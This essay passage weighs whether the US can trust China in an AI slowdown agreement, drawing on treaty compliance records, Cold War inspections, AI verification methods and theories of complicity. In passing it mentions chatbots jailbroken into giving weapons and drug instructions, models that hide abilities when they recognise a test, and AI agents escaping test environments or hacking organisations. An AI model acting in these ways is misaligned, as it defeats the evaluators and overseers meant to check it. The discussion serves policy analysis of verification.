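In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, responded to an article in *Nature* that praised China as the world leader in AI governance. He argued that foreigners should judge Beijing's promises on AI by the failures they can observe. His group took about five minutes to get DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. He asked why a country with so many AI rules did worse at something so basic than a country with hardly any.

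Colville argued that Beijing puts growth and national standing first. Provincial governments have often ignored environmental and safety rules to meet economic targets. He cited a company that was testing self-driving cars within six months of its founding and ran over two pedestrians. He also thought that safer models would have to be less freely available, and that China could not reverse course because Xi had committed it to open source. He predicted that Beijing would put "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflicted. He still wanted China included in discussions, and told readers to test their assumptions and "hope to be surprised".

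Colville relies on observable failures, which are better evidence than speeches, but later events have partly contradicted him. Z.ai and MiniMax both held back abilities or weights in 2026 for safety reasons, which he had thought national strategy would rule out. The United States also does badly when judged by its failures, as Grok and the hacking incidents suggest. A failed safeguard may show that Chinese regulators are weak, or that they care more about political speech than about anthrax, but it doesn't show that Beijing would cheat on an agreement it had signed. It does bear on whether Beijing could make its companies comply.

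### What predicts whether they keep a promise

Two questions sort the cases between governments fairly well. The table divides China's WTO promises into two groups because China treated them so differently. The table's second column is a matter of judgement.

| Agreement | Did keeping it still suit the leaders? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Hong Kong | No, after the 2019 protests | Yes | Open breach, denied |
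| China: WTO tariffs | Mostly | Yes | Kept |
| China: WTO subsidies and technology | No | Often not | Partly broken, disputed |
| China: commercial hacking | Only briefly | Often not | Fewer thefts, then alleged cheating |
| China: South China Sea ruling | No | Yes | Open refusal |
| China: 2020 purchases | No | Yes | Missed |
| China: nuclear tests | Mostly | Except very small ones | Kept, apart from a disputed claim |
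| US: missile defence | No | Yes | Legal exit |
| US: Iran | Not under Trump | Yes | Exit while Iran complied |
| US: Paris | Depended on the president | Yes | Two legal exits |
| US: intermediate-range missiles | No | Yes | Legal exit |
| US: trade rules | Less and less | Yes | Open breach |

In both countries, leaders kept the agreements that still suited them and broke or withdrew from most of the others. This explanation could become circular, because anyone can infer from a broken agreement that it no longer suited the leaders who broke it. Comparisons within one country are better evidence, because regime type can't explain differences in compliance when the political system stays the same. China cut its tariffs on schedule, and every importer could check that it had, but it was slow to report subsidies under the same treaty. The United States went in and out of the Paris agreement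 under the same constitution.

Being able to see a violation matters less when nobody can punish it. Britain watched Beijing take control of Hong Kong and could do little except offer visas. But a country that wins a WTO case can impose tariffs until the loser changes its policy, which probably helps explain why China makes concessions in WTO disputes.

Whether each government compromises or complies also depends on the subject. China compromises over card payments but not over territory, and the United States complied with many trade rulings until it began justifying its tariffs on national security grounds. Both governments now regard AI as a security matter, so whether China kept a promise about chatbot standards would be weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise to slow AI development.

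The two political systems may still produce different kinds of failure. The United States openly withdrew in four of the five American cases, while China did so in none of its six. If the four withdrawals had been spread at random among the 11 agreements, the chance that all four would be American is 5 in 330, or 1.5%. This fits the idea that an open state finds it easier to leave an agreement than to cheat on it. But these agreements are not a random sample. Three of the American ones had withdrawal clauses that presidents could use easily, and the list would omit any cheating by either country that went undetected. In an AI agreement, China would still have good reason to insist on a long notice period for withdrawal, and the United States would have good reason to insist on inspection.

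Eleven agreements is also a very small sample, and most of them are famous because something went wrong. Both countries keep hundreds of others, on matters such as air traffic and diplomatic immunity, and both would look much more reliable if judged by those.

A less famous case may resemble a pacing agreement more closely than any of these. The Montreal Protocol, which China has joined, bans the production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace a new rise in emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. There is no sign that Beijing had ordered the breach, and the foreign measurements helped it enforce its promise. A Chinese AI developer might also break a pacing agreement without Beijing's knowledge, and both governments would then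 want the breach to be detected.

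## Verification in place of trust

Diplomats who want to rebuild trust before they cooperate have the order wrong, argues Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls that the Cold War powers limited their weapons without trusting each other. They used satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections, so neither had to rely on the other's good intentions. Applied to China's political system, this reply runs:

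1. A partner's politics matter to an agreement mainly because they affect whether it would cheat in secret.
2. Verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence, can reveal cheating before it does much harm.
3. The honest side can then stop complying, so it loses little.
4. With good verification, a partner's politics therefore matter much less.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2, especially whether detection would come early enough. The Soviet Union is a good test because American leaders condemned its system throughout the Cold War. Ronald Reagan called it an evil empire in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it in 1987.

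### Missiles and a radar

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Neither let the other's inspectors in. Each government used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. This worked because the agreement limited only what satellites could count, such as missile silos. It didn't limit the warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't detect, and both countries kept adding them.

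The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, then let inspectors check it. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), inspectors had watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles by May 1991. By June 1994 the agency had counted 749 American inspections and 554 Soviet or Russian ones, including continuous monitoring at factories. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and later 10.

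Up to 30 Americans lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and checked the vehicles that came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, satellites couldn't have replaced the Americans because the factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20.

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). American officials date Russia's first tests of a banned missile to 2008. This timing is consistent with the view that inspections had kept Russia in compliance, although its leaders and aims had also changed by then. Inspectors could visit only the sites on the agreed lists, so finding a secret factory would have required satellites and spies.

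The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that in July 1983 an American satellite spotted a secret radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that had been under construction for several years. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1986 Soviet officials privately conceded that it breached the treaty.

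In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that he implied the armed forces had misled civilian leaders about it. Moscow had already decided to dismantle the radar, which never went into service.

The Krasnoyarsk case supports premise 2, but only for slow technologies. The Americans could safely wait six years for an admission because the unfinished radar was useless, but a Chinese developer that broke a pacing agreement would benefit from the violation every month.

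### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision from the final text, which they signed in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, says Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons programme a few months before the signing. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Kenneth Alibek, a former senior manager, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on it, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

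Western governments knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. American intelligence on it was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A Russian émigré magazine reported the leak within months, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident in 1992.

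The breakthrough came in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the programme with Moscow up to 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it existed.

During those same months, American inspectors were living outside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Gorbachev complied with the treaty that had inspectors while lying about the one that didn't. The Soviet political system was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

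Inspection may not explain all of it either. A government that plans to cheat will try to keep inspectors out, so Moscow may have accepted them for missiles because it had already decided to give the missiles up. Even then, a negotiator could learn something about Beijing's intentions from how it responds to a proposal for inspections.

Inspectors might also have struggled with germ weapons, because a vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military biological sites to visits, but its negotiators dragged out the talks over visit procedures until the talks collapsed in 1996. Three of the sites were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

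Defenders of a hard line on China can also cite the Biological Weapons Convention. Without inspections, the closed Soviet state broke its promise, while the open United States, as far as anyone knows, kept its own. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks with no foreign inspectors present. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most of the documents behind Nixon's decision are public, while the Soviet ones are still secret.

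### What inspectors could check in AI

An AI agreement could resemble either treaty, depending on what it limits. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Like missiles, these chips and buildings are hard to hide. But a better training method might fit in a short document, and developing it can look like ordinary research, as germ weapons work did.

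The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit which thinks AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing but lets people keep using existing systems. The plan sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

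- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.

Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the plan would forbid training another model on that scale. It would also forbid keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would take two to five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on the numerical precision.

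Governments in the coalition would trace chips through sales records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak secrets, that the plan would give up America's lead and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They think the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that progress in AI could make it less effective.

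Verification methods differ in whether they need the other country's permission. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an overview for general readers by a pseudonymous writer, uses this distinction. For example, a government can send inspectors home after a diplomatic quarrel, while satellite monitoring can continue. The table compares four methods, and its maturity column is a rough judgement.

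| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | How much computing power a country has, and where | What the chips are doing, and some chips sold before tracking began | Feasible for new chips, because few companies make them; harder for old ones |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Small sites, and the purpose of large ones | In use for other purposes |
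| Technical checks on what chips are running | Whether they are training a new model or running an old one, and how large the training is | Progress that needs little computing power | Early research and testing |
| Evaluators inside companies | What staff are working on, including new training methods | Projects elsewhere that nobody has declared | Needs no new technology, but rivals haven't tried it in AI |

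No single method is enough. Inspectors would learn from chip records how many chips to look for. Satellites could help them find the buildings, and technical checks or resident evaluators could establish what was happening inside.

The technical checks are the least ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, by verifying either that chips only run permitted models or that any training stays within agreed limits. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the second approach as arguably harder, though it would allow some training to continue. A pacing agreement that slowed AI without stopping it would need the second approach.

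Companies could also publish how they divide their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a developer cutting the share it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen don't think basic disclosure would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that fuller auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

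Resident inspectors could start much sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that inspectors from both countries work inside each leading developer. They could question staff and would have read-only access to the company's messages, code and records of chip use. This goes further than Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, because some of the inspectors would work for a rival government.

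Inspection would put trade secrets at risk. The AI Frontiers article replies that spies can already steal them easily, so inspection would change little. But an inspector with full access could legally get nearly all of them, whereas a spy gets only some and risks being caught. Losing these secrets would be especially bad for Anthropic, which wants to keep an American lead and already complains that Chinese companies copy its models. Cryptography might reduce the risk, since Dong writes that it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

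Even with full access, inspectors would find AI models harder to assess than missiles. Dong warns that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. An inspector can count missiles, but an evaluator whose tests find no dangerous ability cannot be sure that the model did not hide one. Limits on chips and training are therefore easier to verify than limits on what a model can do.

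Researchers from both countries are now working on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares verification based on human oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure, and concludes that practical arrangements need more research and testing. China already admits international inspectors to certain civilian nuclear plants and chemical factories, but it has never let foreigners read the internal messages of its leading technology companies.

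### How much trust inspection saves

Imperfect detection can still be valuable. In the earlier example of a pacing agreement, honest cooperation brought a gain (G) of 10 and being cheated brought a loss (L) of 30. Signing therefore made sense only if the probability that the other side would comply was above L/(G + L), or 75%. Suppose verification catches cheating early enough to cut L to 5. The threshold falls to 5/15, or 33%. An American official who thinks Beijing is 40% likely to keep its word should now sign, even though her opinion of the Chinese government hasn't changed.

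Speed of detection matters most here. If the loss grows steadily while cheating goes unnoticed, reducing the loss from 30 to 5 requires catching a breach after three months instead of 18. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to find, and the germ weapons programme took almost two decades. An AI agreement would need much faster detection, which is one reason to have inspectors permanently on site.

Inspection can also expose trade secrets. If each side loses secrets worth 2, the gain from honest cooperation falls to 8 and the loss from being cheated rises to 7. The break-even level is then 7/15, or about 47%, and the same official should refuse. She might accept a less intrusive system, even if it caught cheating a little later.

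These calculations still hold her estimate of Beijing's honesty at 40%. Verification should raise it, because a leader who expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. But the prospect of being caught deters cheating only if the other side would respond to a breach. Wagman's proposed pact therefore combines shared warning signs with enforceable brakes.

### Who else exposes a breach

Inspectors often need an insider to tell them where to look, and insiders take far greater risks in a closed state. A country's political system could therefore affect how well verification works, even though verification was supposed to make that system unimportant.

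In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) writes that courts, companies, journalists, researchers and campaign groups in the United States all influence AI policy and often oppose one another. China, by contrast, has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers since Xi took power in 2012. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a proposed national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

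Companies also face this pressure. Beijing barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm. Wang writes about public debate rather than treaty violations, and she notes that Chinese people can still discuss scams and job losses. But an engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret policy if a professor can't safely criticise a published one.

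The Soviet record supports her concern. The main history of the germ weapons programme draws far more on interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than on declassified records. The most useful of these people could talk only after they had left the country or the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Inspectors could partly make up for a closed state's weaker domestic scrutiny. Suppose, using invented figures, that domestic sources would expose 50% of serious breaches in an open state and 10% in a closed one, and that inspectors would catch 60% in either state by themselves. If the two kinds of detection work independently, adding inspectors raises the total to 80% in the open state and 64% in the closed one. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 16.

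But inspectors may do worse in a closed state, because frightened employees tell them less. If they catch only 40% of breaches there, the total caught is 46%, and the gap is 34 points, nearly as large as before. Verification therefore answers the reliability argument much better for chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure whatever employees say, than for research, where they depend on candid answers. *Local detours on a narrow path* similarly argues that another proposed AI treaty rests on a misunderstanding of how one-party systems work.

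Without inspectors, China would learn more about America than America would about China, because Chinese officials can read American lawsuits, leaked memos and congressional testimony. Washington would therefore probably learn more than Beijing from equal inspection rights, and Beijing might ask for something in return.

### American secrets

American openness has limits too. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and most of Congress didn't know about it. That was in wartime, but both governments now treat AI as a matter of national security. A Chinese inspector who was refused entry to a classified data centre wouldn't be able to tell whether it was being used for translation or for a banned training run. American developers also keep some models for internal use, and the public learned of several of these models only after they had hacked other organisations.

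Dong says that Beijing can't separate tests of American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. A Chinese official would therefore be right to want more than a certificate from an American testing centre, just as an American official would want more than Beijing's word.

Moscow once had good reason to doubt American honesty. After Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, the FBI and the army used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell the Soviets that it was secretly continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception hadn't influenced the Soviet decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention, although the Federation of American Scientists thinks it may have strengthened an existing suspicion. Soviet spies never found a secret American programme because none existed, but without inspections Washington had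 no good way to prove that.

Washington has sometimes accepted such inspections. The plant at Magna belonged to a private company, Hercules, and Soviet inspectors lived beside it for years. But they stayed outside the gate and checked vehicles, whereas AI inspectors would need to go inside and read files. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own research on defences against germ weapons. The convention still has no inspectors. In August 2026 diplomats were again revising a draft report on how to strengthen it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

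American AI companies would probably raise the same objection. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with a trial at one data centre in each country, chosen because it does no military work. Before either had to slow its AI development, both governments would find out how much inspectors can learn and how many secrets the inspections expose.

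## Complicity and making cooperation conditional on reform

A government can keep every promise it makes about AI and still imprison people for their religion or their opinions. If Beijing reported accidents honestly and let inspectors into its data centres, critics could no longer call it unreliable, but they could still argue that working with it makes foreigners complicit in its crimes, or that foreigners should withhold cooperation until it treats its people better.

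### What makes a helper complicit

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) sets out to explain how much blame an accomplice deserves. Lepora has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that often has to deal with brutal governments and militias, and Goodin is a philosopher. In their 2017 summary of the same title, they hold that partners who commit a wrong together are each fully responsible for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution, which can be large or small, close or remote. Someone whose conduct has no effect on the wrong, such as a person who pardons it years later, may not be complicit at all.

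An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame, which in simpler letters is:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

How much blame a helper deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper contributed to it, how responsible the helper is, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's aim. Responsibility depends on whether the help was voluntary and on what the helper knew. A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but she has no choice, so she isn't responsible and deserves no blame. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's aim can still deserve blame for contributing to the wrong.

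Nobody can measure these quantities, but they help in judging excuses. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese police account records that helped them identify the journalist Shi Tao, who had emailed a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo said that the law had compelled it and that it hadn't known what the case was about. Both excuses reduce R, but not to zero, because Yahoo had chosen to run an email service where the police could make such demands.

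Helping can be right even when it makes the helper complicit. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers controlled refugee camps in Zaire and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in protest, while other sections stayed longer because the refugees needed doctors. Complicity is therefore a reason not to help, to be weighed against whatever good the help does.

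### A hotline and a method of control

An incident hotline would contribute almost nothing to repression. Beijing might learn that an American model had escaped its test environment, or that hackers were using one to attack power stations. That information would do little to help it repress the Uyghurs. C and S are both close to zero, so the blame is negligible however bad the repression is.

Methods for making models obey are harder to judge because they work for any subject. To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer collects examples of them and rewards the model for declining, until it also declines similar requests that it hasn't seen before. The same procedure that stops a model from helping someone make nerve gas can be used to censor discussion of the Tiananmen massacre.

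Chinese law requires AI to censor. The Human Rights Foundation (2026), an American campaign group, points out that Chinese regulations make AI uphold "core socialist values". In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the exiled Hong Kong politician Nathan Law (2026) describes AI-assisted censorship across public and private bodies. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, also covers AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and the monitoring of public opinion in minority languages.

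Chinese developers already know how to train a model to refuse, so an American company that explained the basic method would add little to their ability to censor. It could add more by showing them how to resist jailbreaks. A Chinese user who tricks a chatbot into discussing Tiananmen may use the same trick as someone who wants a recipe for anthrax, and a general defence would stop both. A method for making safeguards permanent in open-weight models could also do harm. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Beijing censors, which would have been impossible if DeepSeek had been able to make the censorship permanent.

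The table gives a rough judgement of how useful different safety methods would be to a censor or a police force.

| Method | What it protects against | Use for repression |
|---|---|---|
| Securing a model's weights | Theft by criminals or terrorists | Very little |
| Containing an agent during tests | Escape and hacking | Very little |
| Testing for hidden aims | Loss of control | Little, though it might reveal whether a model is politically loyal |
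| Monitoring what agents do | Loss of control | Some, because similar software can read people's messages |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Misuse by users | Considerable, because it also blocks ways round censorship |

Most of the methods that are important for keeping AI under control are among the least useful to a censor, so an American developer could share them with little moral compromise. To help prevent misuse, it could share a finished filter that recognises questions about biological weapons but withhold the general method for building filters. The Chinese partner might still work out some of the method, but it would have to do more of the work of censorship itself.

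By the same test, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi raises more questions than a hotline to Beijing, though how much the data centre contributes to repression depends on who uses it.

### Lending legitimacy

Foreigners can also help a repressive government by making it look respectable. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about his book of that title, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009) observes that a full compromise tends to legitimize the other side's point of view. He thinks Spain would have found it harder to accept the armed Basque group ETA as a negotiating partner than to make any particular concession to it.

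China has much less to gain from recognition than ETA had. It holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and American presidents regularly meet its leader, so a hotline would hardly improve its general standing.

Making cooperation conditional might gain more on the narrower question of what counts as safe AI. The campaign group Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) warns that China's growing role could normalise a form of AI governance that treats political censorship as part of safety. Researcher Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) adds that Chinese models keep the party's controls when people abroad adopt them, and that the global rules Beijing promotes give little attention to anyone except governments.

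Careful wording can deal with much of this. If the two governments promise to cooperate on "AI safety" without defining it, Beijing can tell other countries that Washington accepts its definition. If the agreement names specific dangers, such as engineered pathogens and AI agents that escape human control, Beijing can't plausibly claim that it covers criticism of the Communist Party.

### Rawls on decent peoples and outlaw states

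The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal peoples should treat some peoples that aren't liberal as equals and not press them to become liberal. He called these peoples "decent". A decent people may have no free elections or equal access to office, but it doesn't seek to expand by force, its law protects basic human rights such as freedom from slavery, and its officials consult the public and answer objections.

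Catherine Audard, a scholar of Rawls, notes that he separates how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members. She thinks his standards for toleration excuse too many limits on human rights. Other critics, including John Gray, object that he still tries to apply a liberal model to the whole world.

China fails even Rawls's relaxed standards. Its officials consult the public on many laws, and it hasn't fought a major war since 1979. But it has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs without trial, and people who press an objection too far can go to prison. Rawls calls states that threaten their neighbours or violate basic human rights outlaw states. The Japan Times' *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (2020) remarked that China and Russia had come to look alarmingly like outlaw states, and took Rawls to mean that decent peoples should avoid dealing with such states except to make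 them reform.

Rawls thought liberal peoples might have to press outlaw states to change by refusing them economic help or membership in arrangements that benefit everyone. A pacing agreement is such an arrangement, so a follower of Rawls could argue for keeping China out. But exclusion would put pressure on China only if China lost more than the others did, and Americans would suffer too if an uncontrolled Chinese system could cause a disaster in America.

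Rawls's rules for war suggest a further reason to sign. He insisted that a liberal people must respect the human rights of an outlaw state's civilians even when fighting that state, because those civilians usually didn't choose the war. Critics want to punish China's government by refusing to sign, but more than a billion people live under that government. If Americans must respect the rights of these people in wartime, they can hardly be indifferent in peacetime to a catastrophe that would kill them.

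### Margalit on rotten compromises

Margalit rules out much less than Rawls does. He thinks most political compromises are good, and that even shabby ones can be worth making for peace. He would refuse only a "rotten" compromise, which is an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime. He calls a regime inhuman if it combines cruelty with humiliation, treating people as less than human.

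Margalit applies the label "inhuman" sparingly, and in 2009 he declined to apply it to Iran's government. China may seem even less likely to qualify, since most Chinese people don't live under the conditions that Uyghurs have faced. But Margalit judges the American Constitution's compromise over slavery rotten because of what it did to one group, even though the Constitution gave many people an unusually free government. A critic could therefore treat the repression in Xinjiang as an inhuman regime within a larger state.

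To count as complicity, an agreement with China would still have to establish or maintain its regime. A pact to prevent an AI catastrophe wouldn't pay for detention camps or surveillance cameras. It might help the Communist Party survive, because a rogue AI system could bring the party down, but the catastrophe would also kill or ruin the people the party oppresses. Few would say that doctors who stop an epidemic in a dictatorship are supporting the dictatorship, even though they also keep its ruler alive.

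Other terms in the same deal could be rotten. Margalit said that most rotten compromises come at the expense of a third party, as the Munich agreement of 1938 came at Czechoslovakia's. Beijing might ask Washington to stop raising its conduct in Xinjiang, or to lift the 2019 restrictions on companies such as Hikvision and iFlytek for their part in surveillance there. Trading some general chip controls for a verifiable slowdown might be acceptable under Margalit's test, but dropping the Xinjiang restrictions would be much harder to defend.

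In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the lectures behind the book, Margalit (2006) makes an exception for even a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation, and says people should accept it. Otherwise, they may tolerate cruelty and humiliation only if there is a real prospect of ending them within a generation, because nobody should sacrifice one generation's lives for the next one's happiness. Putting off human rights until AI is safe could fail this test, because making AI safe could take decades.

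The exception doesn't quite fit AI. A pandemic or a runaway machine kills people without humiliating them, so preventing one isn't strictly preventing worse cruelty. Margalit also gave a stricter answer when asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons. He admitted he had no general recipe, but said a deal might be permissible only if their weapons amounted to coercion. Taken literally, that answer would forbid some harmless deals that his definition of a rotten compromise allows. The definition seems the better guide because it depends on what the agreement does to the victims.

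### What China's critics ask for

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", according to Wang. On 2 July the Human Rights Foundation urged policymakers to approach any such cooperation with "clear-eyed caution". It warned them not to mistake the lack of visible opposition to AI in China for consent, and said they must not ignore censorship, surveillance and repression to secure guardrails.

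The foundation didn't ask Washington to refuse cooperation. An agreement on escaped AI agents or engineered viruses could meet its conditions if American officials continued to speak about repression and kept censorship out of the definition of safety.

Frederick and Denton (2023) take a harder line in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They argue that working with China would let the Communist Party write the rules for AI and could strengthen its army. They count 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries, and conclude that the United States should lead on AI rather than collaborate with "despots."

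Frederick and Denton's evidence about surveillance is a good reason not to develop AI jointly with Chinese security companies. It has little bearing on a hotline, which wouldn't give Beijing surveillance tools or a say in technical standards. They also suggest that cooperation may need a shared vision of how to use AI, but two governments that disagree about free speech can both want to keep control of their AI systems. Their recommendation that American companies release parts of their AI openly might give Chinese engineers more useful technology than many of the safety projects Frederick and Denton oppose.

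### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

Linkage means making cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in another. In August 1972, the Soviet Union imposed an exorbitant tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with the best-known attempt at linkage, a proposal to deny normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

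The threat had an early success. William Korey recounts in *Jackson-Vanik* that in March 1973, when most of Congress backed the proposal, Moscow let 44 educated Jews leave without paying the tax. A Soviet journalist with links to the KGB then announced that the authorities would no longer enforce it. Korey, who campaigned for the amendment, thinks it worked.

The later record is much less clear. In the table, the figures up to 1975 come from an American government memo in the Reagan Library's *USSR* files, which counts visas for Israel. Those for 1979 and 1984 come from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. The 1987 figure comes from George Perkovich's *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law* (1988), and the last figure is Korey's.

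| Year | Jewish emigrants (rounded) | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | Before the amendment |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Trade deal signed, amendment under debate |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Amendment close to passing |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Amendment in force, trade deal cancelled |
| 1979 | 51,300 | Arms treaty signed, Senate approval pending |
| 1984 | 900 | Very poor |
| 1987 | 8,200 | Missile treaty signed |
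| 1990 | 213,000 | Cold War ending |

Perkovich calls the amendment a failure. Jackson had set a target of 60,000 emigrants a year, but the average from 1975 to 1986 was 12,814. In his view, emigration rose when Moscow wanted an arms agreement and fell when relations soured. He quotes Korey himself as writing that détente seemed to be the dominant factor. The amendment was in force in both 1984 and 1990, so it can't by itself explain why more than 200 times as many people left in 1990.

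The fall in 1974 and 1975 is also hard to attribute to the amendment. War broke out between Israel and its neighbours in October 1973, and some Soviet Jews no longer wanted to move there. The government memo partly supports this, since the share of emigrants who settled somewhere other than Israel rose from 16% in 1974 to 37% in 1975. That year, Jewish emigration fell by 35% and ethnic German emigration by 9%, while Armenian emigration rose by 60%. Moscow therefore wasn't closing its borders to everyone. It may have been punishing the group that Congress had championed, or fewer Jews may have wanted to go.

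Congress also undermined its own bargain. Moscow had been willing to allow emigration in exchange for money, but Congress publicized the terms and then reduced the money on offer. In October 1974 Jackson announced that Moscow had given assurances about emigration, and he stated his own target. The Soviet foreign minister privately rejected that account. By mid-December the Senate was about to approve a separate measure that limited credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, when Moscow wanted more than $1 billion over three. On 18 December Moscow publicly denied having given any assurances. The Senate approved the limit the next day, and Moscow cancelled the trade deal in January.

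In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal trade status depend on progress in human rights. American companies lobbied against the condition, and the Chinese government made few concessions. A year later Clinton said China hadn't made enough progress, but he renewed its trade status anyway and dropped the condition.

### Boycotts for Soviet scientists

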